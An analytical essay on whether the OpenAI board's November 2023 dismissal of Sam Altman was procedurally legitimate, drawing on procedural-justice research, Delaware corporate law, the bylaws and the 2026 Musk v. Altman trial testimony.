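# Procedural legitimacy of the OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

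## OpenAI, its board and the five days in November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In 2023 it was a business controlled by a charity, OpenAI, Inc., whose directors could appoint and dismiss the chief executive. On Friday 17 November 2023 four of those directors dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder who led OpenAI when ChatGPT made it famous the year before. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave, Microsoft announced a new research team for Altman to lead, and late the following Tuesday Altman was restored as chief executive. Three of the four directors lost their seats in the settlement.

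The episode still matters to people who think about how to govern AI, because a board that could overrule the people who stood to make money was a safeguard OpenAI had built deliberately and advertised for years. The directors were the first to use that power on a chief executive, and their decision lasted five days.

### A charity in control of a business

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, would benefit all of humanity. In March 2019, Brockman and Sutskever explained that the most dramatic results came from the systems that used the most computing power, and that OpenAI would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years. Selling shares is one way to raise such sums, but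 a charity cannot do it, and the directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders.

OpenAI's solution was a "capped-profit" company. Under the terms that OpenAI (2019) published, investors and employees could hold stakes in the business, but the return on each stake was capped. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. In most scenarios, returns would never reach the cap. It was meant for the extreme case in which the company built AGI and became worth vastly more than it owed its backers.

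In November 2023 the rules on control mattered more than the financial rules. The company's first legal duty was to advance the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles, ahead of any return to investors. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting this priority, even if it cost them some or all of their stake, and the paperwork opened with the warning in a big purple box. The board of the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on matters where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

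The rule on directors' financial stakes may have been stricter by 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that no director could hold a financial interest in OpenAI. In announcing Altman's dismissal, however, the board stated only that its independent members held no equity (OpenAI, 2023). This narrower claim is safer to rely on.

The clearest public account of who held which rights comes from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which opened an investigation three weeks after the dismissal. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), OpenAI, Inc. wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the business, including its strategy and daily operations. Investors could vote only on matters that protected their investment.

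Microsoft was the largest of those investors. It invested $1 billion in July 2019, more in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, about $13 billion in all, but it had no seat on the nonprofit board and no right to one. The 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed it to appoint a director to OpenAI, Inc., but it never did, and the 2023 agreements did not include that right.

Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, with an exception for AGI, and was the exclusive supplier of its computing power. The exception gave the directors considerable leverage on paper, since they would determine whether and when OpenAI had reached AGI, as The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say over Sam Altman* pointed out. A board on which Microsoft had no voice could in principle deny it access to OpenAI's most valuable future technology. In practice, OpenAI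 depended on Microsoft's data centres for everything it did. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI's policy since 2019, which Microsoft accepted, but that this fell short of control.

The other investors had even less protection. Fortune's reporters found nothing in the investment documents like a "key man" clause, which gives investors rights if a named person leaves. The directors of almost any company can dismiss its chief executive, so Confino's (2023) argument that the dismissal was possible only because of the unusual power of OpenAI's directors is slightly too strong. OpenAI was unusual because its investors could not respond by voting the directors out, as shareholders normally can.

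OpenAI has since replaced this structure with one announced on 28 October 2025 and described in its *Our structure*. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the business, but returns are no longer capped. When the change took effect, the Foundation held 26% of the ordinary shares and Microsoft roughly 27%.

### The six directors

At the start of November 2023, the nonprofit board had six members. Three ran OpenAI, with Altman as chief executive, Brockman as president and board chair, and Sutskever as chief scientist. The other three were independent, meaning here that they did not work for the company.

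Adam D'Angelo, who joined in April 2018, was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and a former chief technology officer of Facebook. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, was on the board by the end of 2018. Helen Toner, who joined in September 2021, was a director at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. She had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has been among the largest funders of AI safety work.

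Of the four directors who voted for the removal, Toner and McCauley had the plainest ties to AI safety work. Both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute that began in Britain and got most of its early funding from Open Philanthropy. Sutskever, the chief scientist, shared many of their fears, and the news site Semafor counted him among the directors who worried that the technology could threaten humanity. D'Angelo, a technology executive, had no comparable affiliation, and neither did Altman or Brockman.

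Critics immediately took issue with these backgrounds. *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, an essay Loeber published the day after the dismissal, reconstructs the membership year by year from tax filings and archived web pages and then makes two complaints. The first is that D'Angelo should have resigned when his company launched Poe, a chat service that partly used OpenAI's models and partly competed with them. This was a conflict of interest on its face, though Loeber did not accuse anyone of acting on it.

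Loeber's other complaint was that Toner and McCauley belonged to the same "highly ideological" organisation and would predictably vote together. This complaint is weaker, because sharing a view of AI risk does not give two directors anything to gain from a vote, and a charity whose mission is safe AGI would be expected to recruit people who care about that mission. Loeber also saw a hint of corporate conflict in Open Philanthropy's links to Anthropic, a rival AI company. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's founder, joined the OpenAI board when the foundation gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and left in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Loeber supposed that Karnofsky had chosen Toner as his successor. A reader replied beneath the essay that Open Philanthropy's claim to a seat had lasted only three years and had already lapsed, so Karnofsky could have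 recommended Toner but could not have appointed her.

On leaving the board, Toner (2023) wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". Directors can be wrong or guarded about their own motives, but D'Angelo's vote is also hard to explain if the removal was the safety faction's attempt to slow the company down.

### From nine directors to six

The board had been larger at the start of the year, but three directors had left by mid-July, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023).

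Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, announced in March that he was stepping down from the board. The public explanation, carried by the Malay Mail (2023), was that his venture capital firm, Greylock, was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools, and that he had co-founded Inflection AI, a start-up working on similar technology. Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) gave a different account, citing unnamed sources who said Altman was adamant that Hoffman should go and Hoffman thought the conflict overblown. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, also left in March, without a public reason. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left in July after entering the race for president. He had little choice, since American law bars charities of this kind from taking part in election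 campaigns.

The three seats stayed empty. Semafor reported that Altman had been trying to add directors, and the reader who corrected Loeber on Karnofsky blamed the vacancies on a stalemate among the remaining members over whom to choose.

OpenAI's bylaws, its internal rules, let a majority of the directors act, and four votes are a majority of six directors but not of nine. Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three directors who left had stayed. But four is still a majority of seven, so it would have taken two more directors voting against the dismissal to block it. Hoffman alone might have made the difference in the way Semafor suggested, through his standing as someone who had built companies and handled quarrels like this before, but that is a guess about persuasion that can't be tested. It is fairly clear that Altman helped to make the board small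 enough for four people to act, by pressing Hoffman to leave and then failing to get replacements appointed.

Founders who run start-ups often own enough voting shares to be hard to dismiss. Altman had no such protection because he had chosen to take no equity in OpenAI, a decision that Semafor noted had put off some investors.

### The five days

- Thursday 16 November: The board voted to dismiss Altman and to make Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Altman was speaking at a business summit in San Francisco that day.
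- Friday 17 November: Around noon in California the directors told Altman by video call, took Brockman off the board and announced both changes, without having warned Microsoft. Brockman resigned from the company within hours, as did several senior researchers.
- Saturday 18 November: OpenAI's executives negotiated into the evening over Altman's return and the resignation of the board.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices for talks, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, to replace Murati.
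- Monday 20 November: Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, Sutskever among them, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned.
- Tuesday 21 to Wednesday 22 November: Late on Tuesday evening in California, already Wednesday further east, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. D'Angelo kept a seat on the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined it, as MacLellan reported in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board and what the company needs* (2023).

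Toner formally resigned a week later, and described the decision to remove Altman as one about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Supervising the company was the board's job. The founders had set up OpenAI so that directors without a financial stake could act against the wishes of the investors, the staff and the chief executive, and had required every investor to accept this in writing. Four directors used that power to remove Altman, and the people they were supposed to supervise reversed the decision within a week. Since the directors had the power to remove him, the remaining question is what, if anything, they did wrong.

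## What makes a decision procedurally legitimate

People can call the removal both legitimate and illegitimate without contradiction, because the word has at least three meanings. Richard Fallon, a constitutional law professor at Harvard, distinguished legal, sociological and moral legitimacy in *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (2005). Roughly, a decision is legally legitimate if the law and the organisation's own rules allow it, sociologically legitimate if people accept it, and morally legitimate if it deserves their acceptance. Fallon was writing about constitutions, but the distinction also applies to boards, since a board can follow its bylaws exactly and still find that nobody obeys it.

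Whether people accept a decision is a separate question from whether they should. *Originalism and Legitimacy*, a commentary on Fallon's later work, notes that an observer can report that people accept a legal system without personally endorsing it. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff rejected the removal, but that doesn't establish whether the decision deserved to be rejected.

Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, identified three reasons people accept an organisation: they benefit from it, they approve of it morally, or they understand it and take it for granted. OpenAI's board was probably weakest on the third, since nobody was used to seeing it overrule a chief executive. Employees and investors with money at stake had reasons to prefer one outcome whatever procedure the directors followed.

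Procedural legitimacy is a narrower form of moral legitimacy. A decision has it when the people it affects have reason to accept it because of how the decision-makers reached it, whether or not they like the result. In *Procedural Justice*, a theory of fair process for civil courts, Lawrence Solum asks how anyone can be obliged to comply with a judgment that they believe, or even know, to be wrong. Part of the answer is that an organisation can't decide anything contentious if its members obey only the decisions they agree with. Another part is that when people can't check a conclusion, the care that went into it is about the best evidence they have of whether it is right. Most people at OpenAI were in that position, because they could not see what the directors had seen.

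### Voice, accuracy and respect

Modern research on fair procedure began in the 1970s with John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor. They distinguished process control (over the evidence and arguments) from decision control (over the result). Two people who bargain keep both. If they go to trial, each with a lawyer, they hand the decision to a judge but still choose what evidence and arguments to present. An official who investigates and rules alone takes both away from them.

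Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine various disputes and ways of settling them, leaving out words like "judge" that would have pointed to real legal systems. According to MacCoun's review of the field, *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005), a strong majority thought the trial-like procedure was the fairest. The students were willing to let someone else decide as long as both sides could present their case, an opportunity researchers call "voice".

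People act on this preference outside the laboratory too. In the 1980s New Jersey sent car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to compulsory but non-binding arbitration, hoping to relieve its courts. The share of cases settled privately fell from 92% to 45% because many litigants went to a hearing instead. Both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving money.

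Voice can make fact-finding less accurate, however. Thibaut and Walker found in other experiments that opposing advocates produced a more lopsided set of facts than a neutral investigator did, and concluded that neutral investigation suits "truth conflicts" and advocacy suits conflicts of interest. MacCoun doubts that real disputes divide so neatly. Still, whether a chief executive has misled the board is mostly a question of fact, so letting the chief executive answer isn't enough, and someone who has not taken a side also needs to check what happened.

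Gerald Leventhal, another psychologist, proposed a longer list of standards in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory* (1976), a paper that came out as a book chapter in 1980. It has six rules:

- Consistency: treat people alike, and treat them the same way over time.
- Bias suppression: keep favouritism and self-interest out of the decision.
- Accuracy: use good information and reach a sound result.
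- Correctability: leave a way to put mistakes right.
- Representation: take account of the concerns of those affected at every stage.
- Ethicality: meet general standards of fairness and morality.

*What Is Procedural Justice* (Tyler, 1988) tested which of these rules matter to ordinary people, using telephone interviews with 652 Chicago residents who had dealt with the police or the courts in the previous year. How fair people thought the encounter was explained 24% of the variation in their satisfaction and attitudes beyond what the favourability of the result explained, while the result explained only about 1% beyond fairness. The measure of fairness combined the process with the result, so the 24% is not all due to procedure.

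Tyler also found seven features that independently affected whether people thought a procedure fair. Five match Leventhal's rules: the chance to present one's case, the quality of the decision, the absence of bias, ethical conduct and the opportunity to correct errors. The other two were the authorities' honesty and whether they were trying to be fair. Consistency was not among the seven, although four earlier studies had ranked it highest.

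Thibaut and Walker assumed that people want a voice because it improves their chances of a fair result. Tyler and Allan Lind thought people also care about how an authority treats them, because the treatment shows whether it is neutral, whether they can trust it and whether it regards them as full members of the group. In their account, a polite and attentive hearing is worth something even to a person who loses.

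Much of the evidence outside the laboratory is correlational. The political scientist James Gibson objected that people who already consider an authority legitimate will think its procedures fair, and MacCoun concluded that the causation almost surely runs both ways. If OpenAI's staff trusted Altman more than they trusted the directors, they were likely to judge the directors' procedure harshly whatever it was.

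### Evidence from pay cuts and layoffs

A company that made small mechanical parts lost two large contracts and, to avoid layoffs, cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two plants in the American Midwest. For the experiment in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*, Greenberg (1990) randomly chose which plant would get a full explanation of the cut.

At one plant, the company president met the workers for about 90 minutes, showed them charts of the company's cash flow, repeatedly expressed regret and spent an hour answering questions. At the other, a vice-president took about 15 minutes, mentioned the lost contracts, offered no apology and had time for one or two questions before catching a plane. A third plant, where pay stayed the same, served as the comparison.

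Greenberg measured theft by the share of inventory that went missing without a legitimate reason. During the ten-week pay cut, it was 3.7% at the comparison plant, 5.7% at the plant with the full explanation and 8.9% at the plant with the brief one. The plants' rates did not differ significantly before the cut or after it ended. Twelve of the 52 workers who had the brief explanation resigned during the cut, compared with one at the plant with the full explanation.

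The differences are large, but there was only one plant in each condition, so an unnoticed difference between the plants could account for them. Greenberg also could not separate the effects of the long meeting's additional information, greater regret, extra time and more senior speaker. The study is still useful for judging a board because neither group of workers had any say in the pay cut. If the result is sound, a good explanation helps even when it comes after a decision that people had no part in.

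*An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) examines 45 independent samples on subjects including layoffs, pay freezes, court cases and a smoking ban. It finds that the perceived fairness of a process affects people's reactions more when the outcome is bad, and that people react worst to a bad outcome from a process they consider unfair.

The closest parallel to OpenAI's staff comes from three layoff studies in *Interactive Effects of Procedural Justice and Outcome Negativity on Victims and Survivors* (Brockner et al., 1994), which covered people who had lost their jobs, colleagues who had kept theirs, and employees who knew they would soon have to leave. In all three groups, people reacted worse to outcomes they saw as more severe, but only if they thought the procedure was unfair.

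The psychologist Robert Folger argued that people feel resentment when they can easily imagine a better outcome and the procedure does not justify the one they got. OpenAI's staff could imagine a better outcome, since Altman had been running the company until the Friday the board removed him.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not combine the results statistically, so their review gives no estimate of the size of the effect. Their main table lists only studies that found an interaction between outcome and procedure on at least one major measure. A footnote names five studies that found no interaction and three with some results in the opposite direction. Even a study in the table may give only partial support. In one, of 79 employees disciplined by their supervisors, only five of 18 possible interactions were significant. The pattern is common, but it can't be relied on in any single case.

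Lind and three colleagues surveyed 996 people who had been fired or laid off. MacCoun reports that suing the employer correlated most strongly with how people felt they had been treated during the termination, ahead of how much money they expected to win. These workers could do little beyond suing, and the employees Greenberg studied could leave or steal. Neither group could reverse the decision, as OpenAI's staff and Microsoft could, so the research probably understates how much a badly received decision can harm a board.

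### The six tests

This research, together with the basic requirement that a decision be lawful, suggests six tests of how a board has acted.

- Authority: the directors have the right to take the decision under the law and the organisation's own rules. This is Fallon's legal legitimacy. The psychologists mostly took it for granted.
- Inquiry: people without a stake in the result gather and check the facts before the board decides. Leventhal's rules on accuracy and bias both require this.
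- Hearing: before the decision, the person facing the complaints learns what they are and has a chance to answer them. This is Thibaut and Walker's voice.
- Consultation: the board sounds out, before deciding, those whose cooperation the decision depends on. Leventhal's rule on representation is broader, since it covers everyone affected.
- Explanation: those affected get reasons specific enough to assess. Greenberg's study is the main support for this one.
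- Review: someone independent examines the decision later and can correct it, as Leventhal's rule on correctability requires.

This section leaves out consistency because it means little for a power being used for the first time, and because Tyler found that it had no independent effect. Ethicality and ordinary respect matter, but more as qualities of a good hearing or explanation than as separate steps.

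Of these tests, inquiry and hearing mostly affect whether the decision is right, while consultation and explanation have more to do with whether other people will go along with it. Whether a board gets its way therefore doesn't show whether it was right about its chief executive.

### Is a chief executive owed any of this?

The usual view in business is that a chief executive serves at the board's pleasure, so directors who have lost confidence in one should not have to hold a trial first. This is broadly correct about the chief executive's rights, and it is why authority is kept separate from the other tests. But the procedure also matters to staff, partners and, at OpenAI, the charity's intended beneficiaries, who can all suffer if the directors get the facts wrong.

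How much procedure is appropriate also depends on the reason for the dismissal. If the directors want a different strategy, or can't work with the chief executive any longer, there isn't much to investigate. If they believe the chief executive misled them, they could be wrong, and the claim could ruin the chief executive's reputation. They therefore need to check it, even if the employment contract would let them dismiss the chief executive without any reason.

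A better objection is that surprise can be necessary. A chief executive with a week's warning can rally the staff, call investors, put pressure on individual directors or interfere with the records. Directors may be able to use an emergency power only if they act before the chief executive can respond. Courts accept a similar argument when they freeze assets without telling the owner beforehand.

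A court that issues an order without first hearing the property owner lets the owner contest it soon afterwards. The need for surprise is a good reason to delay the hearing and consult fewer people. It doesn't justify skipping the inquiry, much of which directors can carry out quietly, and it makes a good explanation more important, because everyone else has had no time to prepare. Directors can also put a chief executive on leave and hear the answer before making the removal permanent, although a chief executive on leave can still contact allies.

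The hardest objection for this research to answer is that a procedure can seem fair without being fair. Brockner and Wiesenfeld state that they study people's perceptions, not any objective definition of justice. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, from Thibaut and Walker's group, went further in *Procedure*, arguing that in a democracy one cannot identify acceptable procedures without considering how participants perceive them. MacCoun saw the danger that, if people respond so strongly to courtesy and a chance to speak, managers can use both to get them to accept a bad decision. Workers at Greenberg's two plants took the same 15% pay cut, and he might well have got the same result if the cut had been unnecessary.

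People can also reject the outcome of a fair procedure. MacCoun describes experiments by Linda Skitka in which people who had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction unfair however fair the trial had been. Some of Altman's supporters may have judged his removal in the same way. So the surveys and experiments are decent evidence of what leads people to accept a decision, but poor evidence of what makes it deserve acceptance. The main case for inquiry and hearing is instead that directors who check the facts and listen to the other side are less likely to make a mistake.

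### What to expect of a board that distrusts its chief executive

Authority is the only test that leaves no room for discretion. Even when a decision is urgent, a board must have enough votes, follow the rules for meetings or written consent, and stay within its powers.

In an inquiry, it is reasonable to expect part-time directors to read original documents and not just summaries, speak to more than one source, ask what each source stands to gain, and consider innocent explanations, but not to run a months-long forensic investigation. Their independence will often be a problem. If the complaint is that the chief executive misled the board, the directors are witnesses and possibly victims as well as judges. An outside lawyer can check the central claims for them, though hiring one takes time and increases the risk of a leak.

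The hearing can be short. An hour would meet most of the purpose of this test if the directors put their specific complaints to the chief executive, listen to the answers, and are still willing to change their minds. A call to announce a decision they have already made doesn't count. If they have good reason to fear the consequences of warning the chief executive, they should hold the hearing within days of acting and say before it starts that the decision could change.

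Consultation is the easiest test to make too demanding. Directors whose job is to overrule the staff and investors can't be expected to get their permission, and each extra conversation makes secrecy harder. But directors need to know whether the person they want as interim chief executive will stay in the job, and what their most important partner is likely to do. Metzger (2020) argued in *Considering Legitimacy* that the US Supreme Court may sometimes properly consider how its decisions affect public acceptance of its authority. The argument is easier to make for directors, who are supposed to think about the consequences of what they do. MacCoun notes that people with strong bargaining power often want control of the decision itself, so consultation may not win anyone over, but it would at least show the directors what opposition to expect.

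Lawyers will usually want the explanation to be brief, for fear of a defamation suit or to protect the people who came forward. These are reasonable concerns that justify withholding names and some of the evidence, but staff should still be able to tell whether the complaint is about money, safety, personal conduct or honesty towards the board. *How do We Know When We are Treated Fairly* (2015), a review of research on fairness, lists candour and timeliness among the standards for giving people information. A board that starts drafting its reasons after the announcement will find it difficult to be timely, so it should agree with its lawyers before the vote on what it can say.

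On the day it acts, a board can promise a later review without giving up much secrecy. The promise is most useful to directors who have had to postpone the hearing, because it gives people who doubt them a reason to wait. The review is worth waiting for only if the reviewer can see the evidence, the findings are published and the review could change the result. Neither the directors who acted nor the person they removed should control the choice of reviewer.

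## The board's legal power to remove the chief executive

Hardly anyone argued in November 2023 that the directors lacked the legal power to dismiss Altman. The law firm Foley & Lardner, which criticized most of what they did, assumed in an early 2024 analysis that they had this power. It is less clear how four directors could use it without telling the other two, since a board normally has to invite every director to a meeting before making a decision.

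### What the bylaws allowed

Press reports during the crisis described a bylaw that let a majority of the directors remove any director without warning or a formal meeting. The bylaw's text is public because charities active in California must file their founding documents with the state's attorney general. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) includes the certificate of incorporation, which created OpenAI, Inc. under Delaware law in December 2015, and the first bylaws, which took effect in January 2016.

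A charity has no shareholders to elect and remove its directors. The Delaware Code's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2019) therefore applies the rules about stockholders to the charity's "members". OpenAI's bylaws made the directors the members, so the same six people had two roles in 2023, and each role had different rules for acting without a meeting.

As members, the directors could remove a director at any time, with or without cause. They could do so by signed written consent instead of a meeting, without prior notice. The consent needed as many signatures as the votes required at a meeting with everyone present, which meant four of the six members. These rules were not unusual. Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets a majority remove directors without cause, and lets members act by majority consent unless the certificate provides otherwise. Members who do not sign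 must get prompt notice afterwards.

The six directors could dismiss any officer, including the chief executive, with or without cause, subject to any rights the officer had under an employment contract. *Lessons For Founders From Sam Altman's Short-Lived OpenAI Ouster*, by the law firm DarrowEverett, says that boards generally have wide discretion over officers, although founders often write limits into the certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's 2015 certificate contains no such limit. But the bylaws and state law both required directors acting without a meeting to be unanimous, and a special meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director. So four directors could not dismiss Altman by signing a document while he and Brockman were still on the board, and they could not meet to do it without notifying them both.

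They could get round this by using their two roles in the right order:

1. Acting as members, the four sign a consent that removes Altman and Brockman as directors.
2. The four are now the entire board.
3. Acting as directors, they sign a unanimous consent that dismisses Altman as chief executive and appoints Murati.
4. They notify Altman and Brockman, the two members who did not sign.

This would explain why Brockman lost his board seat the same day the directors announced he would stay on as an executive. If they had left him on the board, they would have needed his signature to dismiss Altman. They may also simply have expected him to side with Altman.

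These bylaws covered only the charity's officers, but Altman also ran the business. The charity could remove him from that role too, because it owned the company that managed the business.

### What the record leaves unsettled

The four steps are a reconstruction from the rules, and the published accounts don't quite match them. According to the announcement quoted in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), Altman would leave the board and Brockman would step down as its chairman, but the announcement did not mention Brockman's board seat. Law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) wrote in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that Brockman was "not part of the meeting", which suggests that the other directors held one.

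If the board removed Altman at a special meeting while Brockman was still a director, it had to give Brockman notice. Delaware courts have long treated decisions taken at a special meeting without the required notice as void. Directors who attend a meeting without objecting give up their right to notice, so Friday's video call might have resolved any lack of notice to Altman, but not to Brockman, who was not on the call.

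The founding documents also contradict each other on membership. The 2015 certificate states that the corporation "shall not have any members", while the bylaws adopted a month later make every director a member. In Delaware the certificate overrides the bylaws. The drafters may have meant only that OpenAI would have no members apart from its directors, and a court would probably try to reconcile the two documents that way. On a stricter reading, OpenAI had no members, so nobody could sign a consent as one. The bylaws also let the board remove a director if the certificate permitted it, but the 2015 certificate doesn't mention removing directors. On that reading, Altman and Brockman would have kept their seats, and the other four directors would have had to call a meeting and invite them.

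OpenAI had probably rewritten both documents by 2023. The 2016 bylaws limited the board to seven directors, but nine were serving at the start of 2023. The bylaws also made the president the chief executive, but in 2023 Brockman was president and Altman was chief executive. The charity's stated purpose in 2015 was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by critics of OpenAI's later plan to end the charity's control, quotes a different purpose, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The same revisions may have removed the contradiction about members.

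Four votes out of six would have been enough to dismiss Altman at a properly called meeting, so the doubt is only about whether the directors could lawfully act in secret. If they took the steps in the wrong order, they could have corrected the mistake by calling a meeting and voting again two days later, though by then Altman's supporters would have been organising against them.

Under the Delaware Code, any director, or any officer whose right to the job is in dispute, can ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to rule on whether a removal was valid. Altman returned within five days without such a ruling. The formal validity of his removal was also not at issue in *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in the spring of 2026 and in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. The consultancy Compass Lexecon (2026), in its case note on the trial,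 lists the claims as breach of charitable trust, aiding and abetting that breach, and unjust enrichment. The closest thing to an official verdict came from the law firm WilmerHale, which accepted in its review for the new board that the old board had acted within its discretion.

The removal therefore passes the authority test, with some doubt about the secrecy.

### Duties to a mission

Directors must also use their powers for proper purposes. According to Foley & Lardner, directors of a Delaware corporation owe it two main duties. The duty of care requires them to be reasonably informed of the material facts before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court judged the directors of a charitable foundation by standards that courts had developed for businesses. It also held,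 as Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out, that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". Lawyers often treat fidelity to the mission as a third duty.

The directors did not owe these duties to OpenAI's investors, because the investors did not own the charity. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation ruled out capital stock, dedicated its property irrevocably to charitable purposes and forbade running it for anyone's private gain. The investors had already accepted in their agreements that the mission came first. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), for example, warned them that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to do so.

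The employees wrote in their letter that the board had told OpenAI's leadership that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with" its mission. Foley & Lardner doubted that the law would let the directors go as far as this language implied. The firm asked whether directors could favour humanity's interests, which are hard to ascertain, and exclude those of the subsidiary's investors and employees.

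The directors had to protect the charity's assets, whether or not they owed a duty to investors. By far the most valuable asset was the charity's control of a business that was worth little without its staff, its computing power and the investors' money. The directors therefore had good reason to care about all three as means to the mission. They could let the company collapse only if they had reasonably concluded that this would be better for the mission, which is difficult to determine in a few days.

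Foley & Lardner also asked whether the directors should have let Altman's success at raising money outweigh any harm they thought he was doing to the mission, and suggested that his swift return showed they should have. But his return is evidence of his bargaining power, and the directors' legal duties do not depend on that.

The firm's doubts about the duty of care are more persuasive. It listed the surprise, Brockman's exclusion, the few minutes' notice to Microsoft and the lack of any plan for the backlash as reasons to wonder whether the directors had considered the relevant information. Even so, a claim in court would have been difficult to win. Delaware judges presume that directors made a business decision on an informed basis and in good faith, and generally find a breach of this duty only where there was gross negligence. Delaware law and OpenAI's bylaws also fully protect directors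 who rely in good faith on reports from the corporation's officers or employees. Four directors who believed what a senior colleague told them about Altman would have had a strong defence even if they had checked very little of it, though so little checking would fall far short of the inquiry test.

There was also hardly anyone who could sue the directors. The beneficiaries of OpenAI's mission are the public, who have no vote and in general cannot sue a charity's directors. State attorneys general act for them, which is why the letter Not For Private Gain is addressed to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Investors and employees had the strongest motive to sue, but the directors owed them no fiduciary duties.

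### Two cases about surprise

Delaware courts can undo a decision that follows the rules exactly if the directors acted unfairly in making it. Two cases about founders who lost their jobs without warning show how far this power extends. Both concern ordinary companies with shareholders, so they are analogies and would not have bound a court ruling on OpenAI.

*Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002) concerned SpectruMedix, a maker of scientific instruments that was short of cash. Joseph Adlerstein, its founder and chief executive, held shares that gave him a majority of the votes. The other two directors arranged for an outside investor to buy enough new voting shares to take control from him. They kept the plan secret from Adlerstein because he could have used his votes to remove them first. At a board meeting in July 2001, they approved the sale and dismissed him. The Court of Chancery held that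 they should have told him about the plan because he had the power to remove them, and it undid what they had done to carry out the plan.

*Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014) reached the opposite result. Eldon Klaassen was the founder and majority common stockholder of Allegro, a Texas software company. In November 2012 the other directors agreed among themselves to replace him as chief executive and told him at a regular board meeting. He discussed staying on as a consultant and appeared to accept the change, but sued about seven months later.

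The Delaware Supreme Court ruled against Klaassen. It held that directors do not have to announce in advance what they will discuss at a regular meeting, and that tricking a fellow director makes a decision voidable, not void. A void decision never had any effect, but a court can cancel a voidable one only if the person complaining has not lost the right to object. Klaassen had lost that right by going along with his removal. The court overruled *Adlerstein* to the extent that it implied such decisions were automatically void.

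Altman's position is closer to Klaassen's, mainly because Altman could not block the decision. Adlerstein was owed a warning because he held enough votes to stop the plan. Altman had no shares to vote, and as one of six directors he could not have prevented the removal even with Brockman's support. Adlerstein's votes were also his property, while a charity's directors hold their votes only to serve its purposes.

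Altman has a reasonable argument that he should have been warned, because the four directors who removed him needed all four votes. If he had learned of the plan and persuaded one of them, the vote would have tied at three to three and the removal would have failed. This was plausible, since Sutskever changed his mind within three days. But a chance to persuade a director is not a power to stop the decision, and *Adlerstein* protected a power that the founder in that case already had. A rule that required warning every director who might persuade a colleague would make written consent useless, because its purpose is to let a majority act without such a warning.

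*Klaassen* would have helped the OpenAI directors only in part. The board in that case removed Klaassen at a regular meeting, for which Delaware law requires no notice, but OpenAI's bylaws required notice of special meetings. Klaassen also lost because he had gone along with his removal. Altman began fighting his within a day, so he would still have been free to challenge any mistake the directors made in the paperwork.

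### David Schizer's testimony

The fullest public statement about when a charity's board should dismiss its chief executive came from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who testified for Musk on 7 May 2026. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he charged $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had received $300,000 to $375,000 by then. He had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees for three years, but had never been an expert witness.

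Schizer told the jury that a nonprofit's directors oversee the people who manage it rather than managing it themselves, and that one of their most important jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. He said it is appropriate for them to discharge a chief executive who they determine is not advancing the mission. He did not limit this to cases of financial loss or misconduct that would justify dismissal under an employment contract.

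The rest of Schizer's evidence on this point was conditional on facts that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume. One was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. He also considered it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information.

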